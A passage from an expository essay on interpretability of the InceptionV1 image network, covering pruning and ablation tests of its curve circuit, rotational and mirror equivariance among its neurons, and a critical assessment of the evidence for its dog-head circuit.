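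The result of such a substitution is hard to interpret without also measuring accuracy with the curve detectors removed. Suppose the network classifies 70% of photographs correctly with its own curve detectors and 69% with the copies. If accuracy is also 69% with no curve detectors at all, the copies contribute nothing. If it is 66%, the copies recover three-quarters of the loss.

### Whether the small weights matter

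The account of the curve circuit leaves out the many small weights. Hamblin and colleagues raise this problem with the thread's diagrams in general. For example, a diagram that shows a car detector with three connections, from windows, wheels and car bodies, omits every other connection into it. They ask what justifies selecting those three, and how much of the neuron's behavior would remain if the others were removed.

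Their method answers the second question directly, by deleting connections. It works on kernels, which are the grids of weights between one earlier neuron and one later neuron. For each kernel, a computer estimates how much the chosen neuron's response would change if the kernel were gone:

importance = average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|,

where *a* is the kernel's contribution at a position and ∂f/∂a is how much the chosen neuron's response *f* changes with that contribution. The researchers added up these scores over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each category, kept the kernels with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. They did not retrain the remaining weights, so whatever still worked must have been in the network already.

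They applied this to 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including a version of Inception, keeping from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels. The typical neuron's responses stayed highly correlated with the originals even after they removed many kernels. For one AlexNet neuron, 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it were enough to produce closely correlated responses. The reduced circuit responded mainly to a magenta dot right of center, although the neuron's feature visualization had suggested something much more complicated.

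For neurons like this one, nearly all the small weights are dispensable on ordinary photographs. But while some neurons kept their behavior with very few kernels, others changed quickly as more kernels were removed. The study did not single out curve detectors, so it doesn't show which kind they are. One test would be to keep only the weights into 3b:379 that the group's account explains and measure the neuron's responses to photographs.

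The study also casts doubt on the thread's usual method of choosing connections by the size of their weights. Keeping the largest weights preserved the neurons' behavior less well than keeping the kernels with the highest importance scores. A large weight has little effect if the earlier neuron rarely fires, or if its only route to the chosen neuron passes through a very weak connection. This matters less for the curve circuit, because the early curve detectors connect to the later ones through a single bottleneck and drawn curves clearly activate both.

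However, correlation does not detect differences in scale. If a reduced circuit's activations were all half the original size, the correlation would still be perfect, but later neurons in the full network would receive half as much input from the circuit. A weight that matters only for rare images can also seem unimportant in a sample of 2,000 photographs.

Some of the missing weights may also have effects that are hard to see by studying one circuit at a time. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the circuits for different categories shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their parts. It hypothesizes that the full network needs inhibition to manage competition between interfering pathways. If so, a weight that one circuit can do without may stop another circuit from interfering with it.

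Pruning and the handwritten copy both test whether a set of connections is sufficient. To test whether a component is necessary, researchers can disrupt it and leave everything else alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a procedure in which researchers run the network on a normal input and an altered one, then insert the component's activation from the altered run into the normal run. If performance drops, the component was necessary.

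For 3b:379, the normal image could contain a matching curve and the altered one an opposing curve. Replacing only the activations of the early curve detectors would show how much 3b:379 depends on them. If 3b:379 kept firing, the line detectors or the unexplained small weights would have to contribute more than the group's account suggests.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar approach to trace circuits through InceptionV1's later layers. The method removes a feature's activation pattern from one layer, finds the pattern that changes most in the next, and matches that pattern to a feature. Because it runs the network with its ReLUs in place, it avoids the main weakness of expanded weights. The 5×5 branches of successive layers, including the one that contains the curve detectors, seem to form connected circuits of their own.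 The study used patterns spread over many neurons because polysemantic neurons had limited the earlier analysis of single neurons in those layers.

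## Equivariance: rotated and mirrored copies of one feature

InceptionV1's curve detectors share one pattern of input weights, rotated to match the orientation each neuron prefers. Olah and colleagues found that, in much of the network, many neurons are rotated, mirrored, resized or recolored versions of others, and the weights between them repeat in the same way. They called this equivariance, a term from mathematics. It saves researchers a lot of work, because someone who understands one neuron in a family understands most of what the others do. It might also help researchers check their interpretations of the neurons, though that is harder to establish.

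### The definition

A function f is equivariant if, for every input x and every transformation g in a given set,

f(g · x) = g · f(x).

Here x is an image and f(x) is the activations it produces in a layer. On the left side of the equation, g transforms the image, and on the right it rearranges the activations to match. Transforming the image and then running the network therefore gives the same result as running the network on the original image and then rearranging the activations.

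The classic example of equivariance is translation in a convolutional network. Mixed3b has 28 positions across an image 224 pixels wide, so each position is 8 pixels from the next. If the image moves 8 pixels to the right, every neuron's map of activations moves one position to the right, except near the edges. The network doesn't have to learn this, because convolution applies the same weights at every position.

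For the curve detectors, f(x) is a list of ten activations, one for each neuron, at a single position in the image. If the ten were evenly spaced, their preferred orientations would be 36° apart. Suppose a curve produces the activations

(0, 0, 3, 9, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Rotating the image by 36° around that position would then produce

(0, 0, 0, 3, 9, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Each activation has moved to the next neuron, and after ten such turns the list is back where it started. InceptionV1's design doesn't require this pattern. The ten neurons have separate weights, so training could have made them unrelated.

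Invariance is the special case in which the activations don't change. An ideal circle detector is invariant to rotation, since a rotated circle is the same circle.

Olah and colleagues point out that a network can also be equivariant without having transformed copies of neurons. Suppose two directions in a layer have the values cos θ and sin θ when the image contains a curve at angle θ. Rotating the image by 36° changes the values to cos(θ + 36°) and sin(θ + 36°), which are weighted sums of the old pair. The same weights work for every θ, so the layer meets the definition of equivariance even though the rotation doesn't simply move values from one neuron to another.

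The loop that Fel and colleagues found in mixed3b's activations is an example of this. When a curve turns by 36°, the component that repeats once per turn advances by 36°, and the component that repeats twice advances by 72°. *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for autoencoders trained on synthetic images, where one matrix describes how the activations change as the images rotate.

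### Where the definition holds only roughly

Even translation equivariance is inexact, because pooling and other steps that shrink the grid break it for small shifts. Olah and colleagues set these steps aside. Suppose a row of activations is 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5 and the next layer keeps every second value, starting with the first. It gets 0, 0, 0. If the pattern moves over by one place, the row becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0 and the next layer gets 5, 5, 5 instead of a shifted copy of its earlier output.

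Engineers call this aliasing. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how much it affects equivariance. They applied a transformation of size t to an image, undid it on the network's output, and calculated how fast the result changed as t increased from zero. This rate is zero for a perfectly equivariant network. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from shrinking the grid and from non-linear steps such as the ReLU, which can create detail too fine for the grid to represent.

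A square grid fits onto itself only after quarter turns, so rotating a 5×5 grid of weights by 36° causes some blurring. The curve family also has gaps, so rotating an image can turn a curve to an orientation that has no neuron of its own.

Some families don't fit the definition even in principle, because their transformations don't form a group. A group is a set of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a transformation in the set, and each one can be undone. The ten rotations by multiples of 36° form a group. A finite set of circle detectors fails under enlargement because the largest detector has no larger neighbor for its activity to move to.

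### The kinds of equivariance

| Kind | Examples | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curve, line and high-low frequency detectors | Mostly early layers |
| Scale | Circle detectors | Small ones in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Hue | Neurons for one hue surrounded by the opposite hue | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue with rotation | Neurons for one hue beside the opposite hue | Early layers |
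| Reflection | Dog snouts, S-curves, a human beside an animal | Prevalent in the middle layers |

Families of rotated features differ in how far a feature must turn before it matches itself. A straight line looks the same after a 180° turn, so line detectors need to cover only half the circle. Some hatched-texture detectors repeat after 90°.

Gorton's automatic method for grouping mixed3b's features also found this difference. The method learns to predict the activations for 16 rotated and 16 mirrored versions of an image from the activations for the original, so it shows how each feature looks under all 32 transformations. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature did so after half a turn. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained on the same layer without the rotated images, did not separate the families as clearly.

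Neurons that respond to one hue beside another combine two transformations. Take a neuron that detects green on the left and purple on the right. Turning it by 180° puts purple on the left, and so does replacing each hue with its opposite. In the notation of Olah and colleagues,

(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°).

Twelve hues and twelve orientations would therefore give 72 different detectors, not 144.

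In the middle layers, rotated copies of a feature become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common. This is probably because of what the training photographs show. A small patch can contain an edge at any angle, but a dog's head is nearly always upright and faces left about as often as right. Detecting edges at many angles and snouts facing either way is therefore useful to the network, while detecting upside-down snouts would rarely help.

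Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured the decline of rotated copies without inspecting neurons by eye. For each channel c, they rotated an image and searched the layer for the channel c′ whose original map, rotated by the same amount, matched best:

equivariance of c = maximum over c′ of correlation(f(g · x)_c, g · f(x)_c′).

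They compared this with a score for invariance, which allows no change of channel. In six networks trained on ImageNet, including a later Inception model, equivariance exceeded invariance by more in early layers than in late ones. The best match among hundreds of channels will be fairly good by chance, so the equivariance score is hard to interpret on its own, but the comparison supports what Olah and colleagues saw. The method handles only quarter turns, and the researchers did not test mirroring.

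Olah and colleagues also included looser cases: short-snouted and long-snouted versions of a dog-head feature, the same feature for humans and for dogs, and variants for different camera perspectives in a network trained on photographs of places. They conceded that these aren't equivariance in the classical sense but thought they were essentially the same thing.

Calling the snout and species cases equivariance seems too generous. Anyone can rotate any image by 36° without knowing anything about the network, so the equation f(g · x) = g · f(x) can be tested and could turn out to be false. There is no comparable operation for lengthening a snout, because many images, such as a picture of a truck, don't contain one. If g means only "whatever turns the images that most activate the first neuron into those that most activate the second", almost any two neurons could count as a family. Camera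 perspective is closer to rotation, since moving the camera is a real operation on a scene, but a single photograph doesn't contain enough information to carry it out. The snout and species cases may still have something in common with true equivariance if the paired neurons have matching weights with one input exchanged for another. "Variants of a feature" would be a safer name for them.

### Three types of circuit

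The symmetry in the neurons comes from symmetry in the weights. Olah and colleagues sorted the circuits by whether the inputs, the outputs or both have transformed copies.

In an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, only the output neurons have rotated or mirrored copies. For example, some later neurons detect a human beside an animal, and each has a mirrored partner that detects them with sides swapped. Human detectors excite each of these neurons from the side where the human should be and inhibit it from the other side. Other neurons, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite. Both partners use the same inputs, and their weights are mirror images. High-low frequency detectors are built the same way, but with rotated copies.

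An equivariant-to-invariant circuit combines rotated copies of a feature into a neuron that responds the same way at every orientation. One example is a center-surround unit that detects a green spot surrounded by purple. At the right edge of the spot, green is on the left and purple is on the right, so the color contrast unit that prefers this arrangement should excite the neuron there. At the top edge, the unit that prefers purple above green should excite it, and so on around the spot. Rotating the image changes which contrast unit fires at which edge, but the total excitation stays the same. A center-surround unit for a purple spot surrounded by green can use the same contrast units from the opposite positions.

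Each circuit's weights can be arranged in a table with a row for each input, a column for each output and a small grid of weights in each cell. The high-low frequency circuit has two rows, one for fine texture and one for smooth texture, and a column for every orientation. Its grids rotate from column to column. The center-surround circuit has a row for every orientation of the contrast units and two columns, one for each kind of spot, and its grids rotate from row to row. Olah and colleagues describe the second circuit as the same weight pattern transposed, meaning that its rows and columns are exchanged.

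Both designs can appear in quick succession. For example, the network combines a general color factor and a black-and-white factor into neurons that detect black and white on one side and color on the other, then combines those into neurons that detect black and white in the center with color around it. Designs also recur at different sizes. An early layer builds a small circle detector from small curves, and a later layer uses the same pattern to build a large circle detector from large curves.

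In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, the inputs and outputs both have copies, so each weight depends on the relation between the two neurons it connects. Olah and colleagues illustrated this with two layers of center-surround units for different hues. Each unit in the earlier layer excites the later unit for the same hue, inhibits those for slightly different hues, and has almost no effect on those for very different hues.

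As an invented example, suppose each layer has six such units, spaced 60° apart on the color wheel.

| Distance between the two hues | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0° | +3 |
| 60° | −1 |
| 120° or 180° | 0 |

Six inputs and six outputs have 36 weights between them, but these three numbers determine all of them. The weight from red to yellow equals the weight from yellow to green, because each pair is 60° apart. Olah and colleagues give the general rule as

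W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where T replaces each neuron with its transformed copy. For rotated features, the position within the grid has to rotate as well. The connection from early to late curve detectors follows this version of the rule.

It is easy to show that this rule passes equivariance from one layer to the next. Let h(a) be the activation of input neuron *a* for the original image, and let h′ be the activations for the transformed image. If the inputs are equivariant, then h′(T(a)) = h(a). For the transformed image, the total going into T(b) is

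sum over a of W(T(a) → T(b)) · h′(T(a)) = sum over a of W(a → b) · h(a),

which is the total that *b* received for the original image. If the two neurons also have the same bias, they have the same output after the ReLU. The later layer is then equivariant too, and the argument can start again with the layer after it.

In InceptionV1 the rule is approximate, and the published diagrams make it look more exact than it is. For them, the researchers chose hue units with straightforward connections and four curve detectors at 90° intervals with clean weights. They mention that other units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have correspondingly more complicated weights.

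### What the symmetry is evidence for

Nobody programmed InceptionV1 to learn rotated copies, and its ten curve detectors had no relation to each other when training began. If the researchers were only imagining that one neuron detects curves, they would be unlikely to find nine others that fit the same account at other angles, and even less likely to find that the weights of all ten are rotated versions of one another. The pattern in any one neuron's weights is therefore unlikely to be noise that the researchers misread as meaningful.

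However, training on symmetric images could produce symmetric weights whatever the neurons detect. Photographs are roughly symmetric, since edges occur at all angles and scenes remain plausible when mirrored. Suppose the ten "curve detectors" really detected the rims of clocks. A network that benefited from detecting clock rims at one angle would benefit from detecting them at others. The weights would still be rotated copies of one another, even though the label was wrong for all ten neurons.

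How much evidence ten neurons provide depends on whether mistakes in interpreting them are independent. If researchers misread one neuron in five and their mistakes were unrelated, they would misread all ten about once in ten million cases. If the ten neurons are copies and the researchers make the same mistake about each, they misread all ten one time in five, as often as they would misread a single neuron. Symmetry shows that the neurons are versions of the same feature, so they don't provide ten independent confirmations of what that feature is.

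Symmetry helps researchers choose between labels for a family of neurons when the labels imply different symmetries. Cups seldom appear upside down in photographs, so a network would be unlikely to learn a detector for inverted cup rims. A family that covers all orientations is therefore more likely to detect simple geometry than a particular kind of object. Symmetry is also good evidence that a response is not an accidental second function of one neuron, since an accident is unlikely to recur in rotated form across a family. Researchers still need experiments, such as those with drawn arcs and angles, to show that the shared feature is a curve.

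### A network forced to be symmetric

Olah and colleagues tested their account by training a network loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet. Like networks other researchers had already designed, it forced the weight rule to hold exactly for rotations as well as translations. Half of its neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies, 22.5° apart, and the other half had to be invariant to rotation.

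In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they found analogues of many of InceptionV1's large rotated families:

- Curve detectors.
- Boundary detectors.
- Divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out.
- Oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur parting in a particular way.

They called this a "successful prediction of interpretability". They wrote that researchers who do qualitative work should always worry that they are fooling themselves, and that predicting which features will form in a different kind of network is not trivial. They took the result as confirmation that they understood InceptionV1 correctly.

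The result is encouraging because the design required only that each feature have rotated copies, not that any feature be a curve. Four recognizable families are hard to dismiss as coincidence, and oriented fur is a fairly specific feature to find again.

Still, "successful prediction" is a strong description. The article introduces the experiment with the open question of whether such models learn the same features or something entirely different, and it lists no predictions made in advance. The researchers judged the resemblance by eye, from side-by-side pictures of each network's features, and they had already spent years looking at InceptionV1's. They did not report how many of InceptionV1's families lacked an analogue, or test the new curve detectors with drawn curves.

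The network also classified images with "abysmal" accuracy, according to Olah and colleagues, who said they had put no effort into tuning it. It is therefore unclear whether a well-trained network of the same design would have the same features, though the low accuracy doesn't make the features in this one unreal.

The experiment can't settle the dispute about labels either. If the original curve detectors responded to clock rims, a second network trained on the same photographs might learn clock rims too, and the pictures would again look alike. The experiment is stronger evidence that training on ImageNet reliably favors these features than that researchers have described them correctly. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the list of families beforehand, have people match the pictures without knowing which network each came from, and measure tuning curves for every claimed match.

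### Why training produces symmetric layers

Later work has given the rival reading a firmer basis. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, explain how symmetric data could lead to symmetric weights, without any assumption about what the neurons detect. Their argument for mirrored images has four steps:

1. Start a network with random weights, and start a twin with the same weights mirrored left to right.
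2. Train the first network on a sequence of images, and train the twin on the mirrored sequence. The twin's weights remain the mirror image of the original's throughout.
3. If each image is as likely as its mirror image, the twin is as likely an outcome of ordinary training as the original.
4. According to a recent conjecture, two networks with the same design and training data usually differ mainly in the order of their neurons. If so, reordering the first network's neurons should nearly turn it into its twin.

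The last step means that mirroring all the weights has almost the same effect as renumbering the neurons. So each neuron must be roughly symmetric or have a roughly mirrored partner, which is the weight rule of Olah and colleagues.

To test this, Bökman and Kahl averaged the weights of a trained network with those of its mirrored copy, after reordering the copy's neurons to match. Averaging two unrelated sets of weights normally ruins a network's accuracy. If the two sets are nearly the same, accuracy should hardly fall.

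| Network and training | Relative loss of accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|
| VGG11 on small photographs, with mirrored copies added | 4.0% |
| VGG11, without mirrored copies | 5.0% |
| VGG11, with a penalty for treating mirror images differently | 0.2% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, older standard training | 3.8% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, with the same penalty | 0.5% |

The ResNet50 with older standard training lost 2.9 percentage points. Other researchers had reported a loss of 20 points when averaging two separately trained ResNet50 networks. The VGG11 networks lost little even without mirrored copies added to the training data, presumably because ordinary photographs are already close to symmetric.

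This explains why mirrored partners form, but a network could in principle treat mirror images alike without them. Bökman and Kahl describe a case in which an important feature appears in several orientations in every image, so the network needs to detect only one. Its outputs would be invariant on those images, but its layers would not be equivariant.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that, under certain conditions, a symmetry of the whole network must also hold in every layer. The main condition is that the network's weights are identifiable, meaning that any other weights computing the same function differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the neurons. The core of the proof can be illustrated with a classifier that gives exactly the same answer for every image and its mirror image. Mirroring the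 weights of its first layer leaves its overall function unchanged. Because the weights are identifiable, the mirrored version must be a reordering of the original, so each first-layer neuron is either symmetric or has a mirrored partner. The same reordering has to carry through the later layers.

The theorem doesn't yet cover InceptionV1, which uses ReLUs. With ReLUs,

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x,

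so a pair of neurons can pass a value along as if there were no ReLU at all. This allows very different weights to compute the same function, and mathematicians have only partial results on when deep ReLU networks are identifiable. Shahverdi and colleagues saw the effect of a similar loophole in small networks trained on photographs. With a non-linear function that fits the theorem, the first layer consisted largely of symmetric filters and mirrored pairs, some with the signs reversed. With a function that resembles the ReLU, a network trained to reproduce its input learned many filters paired with their own negatives.

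The theorem is also about networks whose outputs are exactly equivariant, and ordinary training doesn't require InceptionV1 to treat an upside-down dog like an upright one. So the theorem can't explain the rotated families in the early layers. Symmetry in small patches of the image is a more likely cause, and an experiment by Bruintjes and colleagues is consistent with that. They trained a small network on handwritten digits in three ways: with upright digits, randomly rotated digits, and rotated digits that the network had to label by both number and rotation. Rotating the digits made no significant difference to equivariance until the late layers. In the early and middle layers, all three networks learned rotated copies of features much more than single features that ignored rotation.

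Symmetric data may still produce symmetric weights, even though making the data more symmetric had no visible effect on the early layers. Upright digits already contain strokes at many angles, so a neuron with a small window may see much the same variety either way. Training on images in which strokes at certain angles are rare would test this. If the data is responsible for the symmetry, the detectors for those angles should be missing or weak.

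Having few neurons may also make a network more equivariant. When Bruintjes and colleagues trained networks of four different widths, the narrower ones were more equivariant to translation, and they suggested that equivariance arises from a need to represent images compactly. Gruver and colleagues compared hundreds of trained models and found that larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant, whatever their design. These results aren't directly comparable, because Bruintjes and colleagues measured the layers inside small networks, while Gruver and colleagues measured how the final output responded to tiny shifts. Neither study measured rotated families like those in InceptionV1, so it is still unknown how much a shortage of neurons contributes to them.

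## Invariance built from cases: the dog-head circuit

A network that names dog breeds should give the same answer whichever way the dog faces. InceptionV1's middle layers have separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing snouts, so at some point the network has to treat the two directions alike. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit that does this for dogs' heads, ending in neurons that they believe respond to a dog's head in any pose. If they are right, this is an example of a meaningful feature and an understandable circuit much more complex than edge and curve detectors.

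### A neuron for dogs' heads

The published argument for the feature starts with an optimized image and a set of photographs. Olah and colleagues admit that the geometry in the optimized image is "not possible", but they found the image very informative about what the neuron responds to, and the photographs were consistent with it.

In his 2020 talk, Olah raised two other explanations for one such neuron, 4b:409. It might detect only snouts, over a large window, or it might detect a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Photographs of dogs can't rule out either explanation, because a dog's head has both. The optimized image combines a snout, eyes and fur in an overall structure, which Olah took to confirm that the neuron detects something more like a dog's head.

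This is decent evidence against the snout explanation, since the optimization probably wouldn't add eyes unless they raised the activation. The usual limits of optimized images still apply, and the impossible geometry is ambiguous. The image might merge several poses that the neuron responds to, or the neuron might respond to the right parts regardless of their position.

### Two pathways that join

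The group's diagram of the circuit has 14 neurons in four layers: two in mixed3b, four in mixed4a, six in mixed4b and two in mixed4c. Over three layers, the network keeps one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. Neurons in the same layer aren't connected, so the inhibition runs from a neuron for left-facing heads in one layer to a neuron for right-facing heads in the next, and vice versa. Both pathways excite later neurons, which respond to heads facing either direction.

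Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The network detects two cases separately and then responds to either one. It is one of their "circuit motifs", a term they borrowed from systems biology for patterns that recur in many circuits. The complex Gabors of conv2d1, which respond to an edge whichever side is darker, are a much simpler example.

The weights also have a spatial pattern. Some neurons in mixed4b detect a head together with a neck. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) showed how a detector of right-facing heads with long snouts connects to one of these neurons. The detector excites the neuron only from the right side of the window, where the head of a right-facing dog should be. For the mirrored neuron, the head has to be on the left.

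The neurons that join the two pathways are connected differently. One of the group's diagrams shows four head detectors in mixed4a connecting to 4b:418. Each detector excites 4b:418 over a region that extends from the center in a direction that depends on which way the head faces, so the snouts end up in the same place.

An invented example with a single row of positions shows how this works. Suppose a head detector fires at the middle of a head, and the snout is one position in front of that. A left-facing head then has its snout at position 0 if its middle is at +1, and a right-facing head does if its middle is at −1. The later neuron could have these weights:

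| Position of the head's middle | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from left-facing head detector | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Weight from right-facing head detector | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Either head gives the later neuron its maximum of 2 when the snout is at position 0. If the left-facing head moves to −1, its snout is at −2 and the neuron receives no input. The two rows are mirror images, and Olah and colleagues point out the same flip in the real weights in their later article on equivariance.

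### The logic in numbers

Olah and colleagues say that the mutual inhibition gives the circuit some properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two things is true. A simplified version, with invented numbers and no positions, shows why. Let L and R be the activations of an early left-facing and an early right-facing detector. The next layer computes

L′ = max(0, L − R) and R′ = max(0, R − L),

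and the final neuron outputs L′ + R′.

| Image | L | R | L′ | R′ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both in the same place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inhibition also sharpens the contrast between the directions. If a left-facing head gives L = 1 but also weakly activates the right-facing detector (R = 0.4), the next layer has L′ = 0.6 and R′ = 0.

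Expanded weights that skip the middle layer would cancel out in this circuit, as they do for some boundary detectors, so researchers have to analyze it one layer at a time.

The stronger the inhibition, the closer the circuit comes to XOR. Suppose L′ is max(0, L − kR) and R′ is max(0, R − kL), where k is between 0 and 1. Their sum is 1 for a single head and 2(1 − k) for two heads in the same place. For two heads, the sum is 2 with no inhibition and 1 with k = 0.5, which is an ordinary "or". It is 0 only when k = 1. The group didn't report a number that would show which of these cases the real circuit resembles.

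This hardly matters for photographs of two heads, because two dogs can't have their heads in the same place. It matters more for a dog facing the camera, whose head might excite both early detectors about equally, say at 0.6 each. With k = 1, the output would be 0, and the neuron would not respond to one of the most common views of a dog. If the neuron does respond to every pose, either the inhibition is weaker than k = 1 or front views reach the neuron by another route.

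*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) studies units that respond similarly to mirrored views, such as the left and right profiles of a face, and describes this as a partial invariance. A neuron can respond similarly to both profiles without responding to the views in between. Until someone measures the dog-head neurons' responses to those other views, it would be safer to say that they respond to both profiles than to call them "pose-invariant".

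### Arrangement or a jumble of parts

Olah and colleagues found the circuit striking because the network could have detected dog heads much more crudely, by responding to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout largely regardless of where each part was. They were somewhat surprised that training produced the more sophisticated solution.

The jumble is a serious rival. Among the skeptical work they cite is a 2019 paper by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, who found that models using only a "bag" of local features could approximate these networks surprisingly well on ImageNet. Let E, F and S be 1 if the window contains eyes, fur and a snout, and 0 otherwise. A jumble detector could compute

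max(0, E + F + S − 2),

which is 1 when all three parts are present, in any arrangement, and 0 otherwise. It is invariant to pose without needing any separate cases. On ordinary photographs of dogs it would give much the same answers as the circuit, because real heads have their parts in the right places. Telling the two apart takes unusual images:

| Image | Circuit with two cases | Jumble detector |
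|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head in profile | Fires | Fires |
| Same head with eyes and snout moved to the wrong places | Fires weakly or not at all | Fires |
| Left and right profiles superimposed | Fires weakly, if the inhibition is strong | Fires |

The parts would have to stay intact, since cutting through an eye could stop either detector from responding. Even then, a weak response to a rearranged head would not prove that the network uses two cases, because a single neuron could respond only when the snout is below the eyes, regardless of whether it is to the left or right.

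Mirroring photographs would test for the two cases directly, just as rotating photographs tests the curve detectors. Flipping a photograph of a left-facing dog should turn off the left-facing detectors and activate the right-facing ones, while barely changing the activation of 4b:418. Olah and colleagues don't report running this test on this circuit.

### What the published evidence supports

The case for the circuit therefore rests on optimized images, photographs and a reading of selected weights. The weights are the strongest evidence. If the neurons are labeled correctly, the head neurons excite the later neurons from the positions where heads should be, which might not have been so. But a head can only be on the left or the right, so the weights for one head-with-neck neuron had a fair chance of matching the account by luck. Its mirrored partner adds little, because training on photographs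 tends to produce mirrored weights whatever the neurons detect. The converging snouts match the account more specifically.

The labels are also less certain than those in the curve circuit. Olah compares feature visualizations to variable names in a program, because they suggest what a neuron does but aren't decisive. He says anyone who doubts a label can trace the weights back another layer, and so on to the pixels. This is a lot of work for a neuron in mixed4b, and mistakes can accumulate. If each of four labels in a chain independently had a 90% chance of being right, there would be only about a 66% chance that all four were right.

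Olah and colleagues note in a footnote that neurons detecting parts of the head also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways that avoid the left-right split. For example, a neuron in mixed4a that responds to snouts facing either way could excite 4b:418 without involving the oriented head detectors. Nobody has reported how much each route contributes to the final response.

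Suppose a right-facing head raises a neuron's total by 10, with 4 coming from the oriented pathways and 6 from the direct ones. The published weights are consistent with this split, which would make the neuron mostly a jumble detector with some help from the two cases. If the oriented pathways contributed 9 instead, the group's account would explain nearly all of the increase. Switching off the oriented head detectors and measuring the remaining response would give a first estimate of the split.

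Olah and colleagues suggested using a 3D model to generate dogs' heads at different angles, which would also help with the front views. They planned a later article that would analyze the circuit in depth and test their theory by editing the weights. Neither the 3D-model work nor the article seems to have been published. None of the nine articles Distill lists in the thread is a study of dog heads, and the one on equivariance returns to the circuit only briefly, to show the weights that join the two directions.

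The only trace of an experiment is a slide in Olah's 2020 talk, which reports that removing the right-facing head-with-neck detector causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. The account predicts this kind of result, and it suggests that the neuron matters to the network's answers. But the slide gives no numbers and no results for animals that face left. If removing the neuron hurt the classification of those animals just as much, the experiment would show only that the neuron is useful.

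Removing a neuron also can't show whether the two pathways inhibit each other or whether the joining step works as described. Setting only the inhibitory weights between the pathways to zero would be more informative. In the simplified version with k = 1, this edit would leave the response to a single clean profile at 1 but raise the response to superimposed profiles from 0 to 2, a change that a jumble detector would not show.

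### Comparison with the low-level cases

| Published evidence | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors | Dog-head neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized images and strongly activating photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photographs from every level of activation | Yes, for one neuron | No | No |
| Responses to controlled artificial images | Yes | Yes | Suggested, no results |
| Reading of incoming weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, for selected weights |
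| Hand-built copy of the circuit | Yes | No | No |

The dog-head circuit is the weakest of the three. In his 2023 talk, Olah said that anyone who wants to be confident about a neuron should investigate it as thoroughly as the curve detectors were. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said the largest circuit that researchers had "really carefully understood" had about 50,000 parameters, the size of the hand-built curve circuit.

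This is unfortunate because the dog-head circuit addresses the more important disagreement. Someone who believes that networks recognize animals by texture can accept everything Olah and colleagues found about curves. That person would find it much harder to accept a demonstrated dog-head circuit, since it would show that the network detects which way a head faces and where it joins the neck. Reading the weights was perhaps as easy as the group had expected, but the tests that would persuade a skeptic had still not been done.

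The weights fit the two pathways well, so it is still reasonable to think the pathways exist. There is much less reason to be confident that they produce most of the final response.

### Later tests of high-level circuits

Later work has improved the methods but hasn't settled how the dog-head circuit works. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* traces a circuit in the same network that ends in a feature for dogs with fluffy white fur and two features that seem to detect dogs' legs. It doesn't test whether the network joins left and right cases.

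Researchers now usually expect the evidence for a circuit to include an intervention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the common workflow for finding circuits by hand: choose a behavior, decide what counts as a component, intervene on components to find the important ones, interpret each one, and evaluate the result. The dog-head study interprets the components thoroughly but reports almost nothing on intervention or evaluation.

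*Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska, 2026) tests connections as well as components in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The method removes the object from a copy of a photograph and fills in the background. It then runs the network with activations from the original photograph along the circuit's connections and activations from the altered copy everywhere else. If the network still behaves as it did on the original, the circuit is sufficient. Applying this test to 4b:418, with activations from the original dog photograph only along the oriented pathways, would help measure how much of the response those pathways can produce without the direct ones.

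Researchers can also swap one feature for another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes suppressing Mars features and activating Earth features in a network that handles both images and text. The later features and the final output changed to match Earth. The equivalent test for dogs would replace the activations of the left-facing head detectors with those of their right-facing partners, with positions mirrored to match. If the group's account is right, activity should shift from the left-facing head-with-neck neurons to the right-facing ones, and the activation of 4b:418 should barely change.

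## Polysemantic neurons and the claim that features are fundamental

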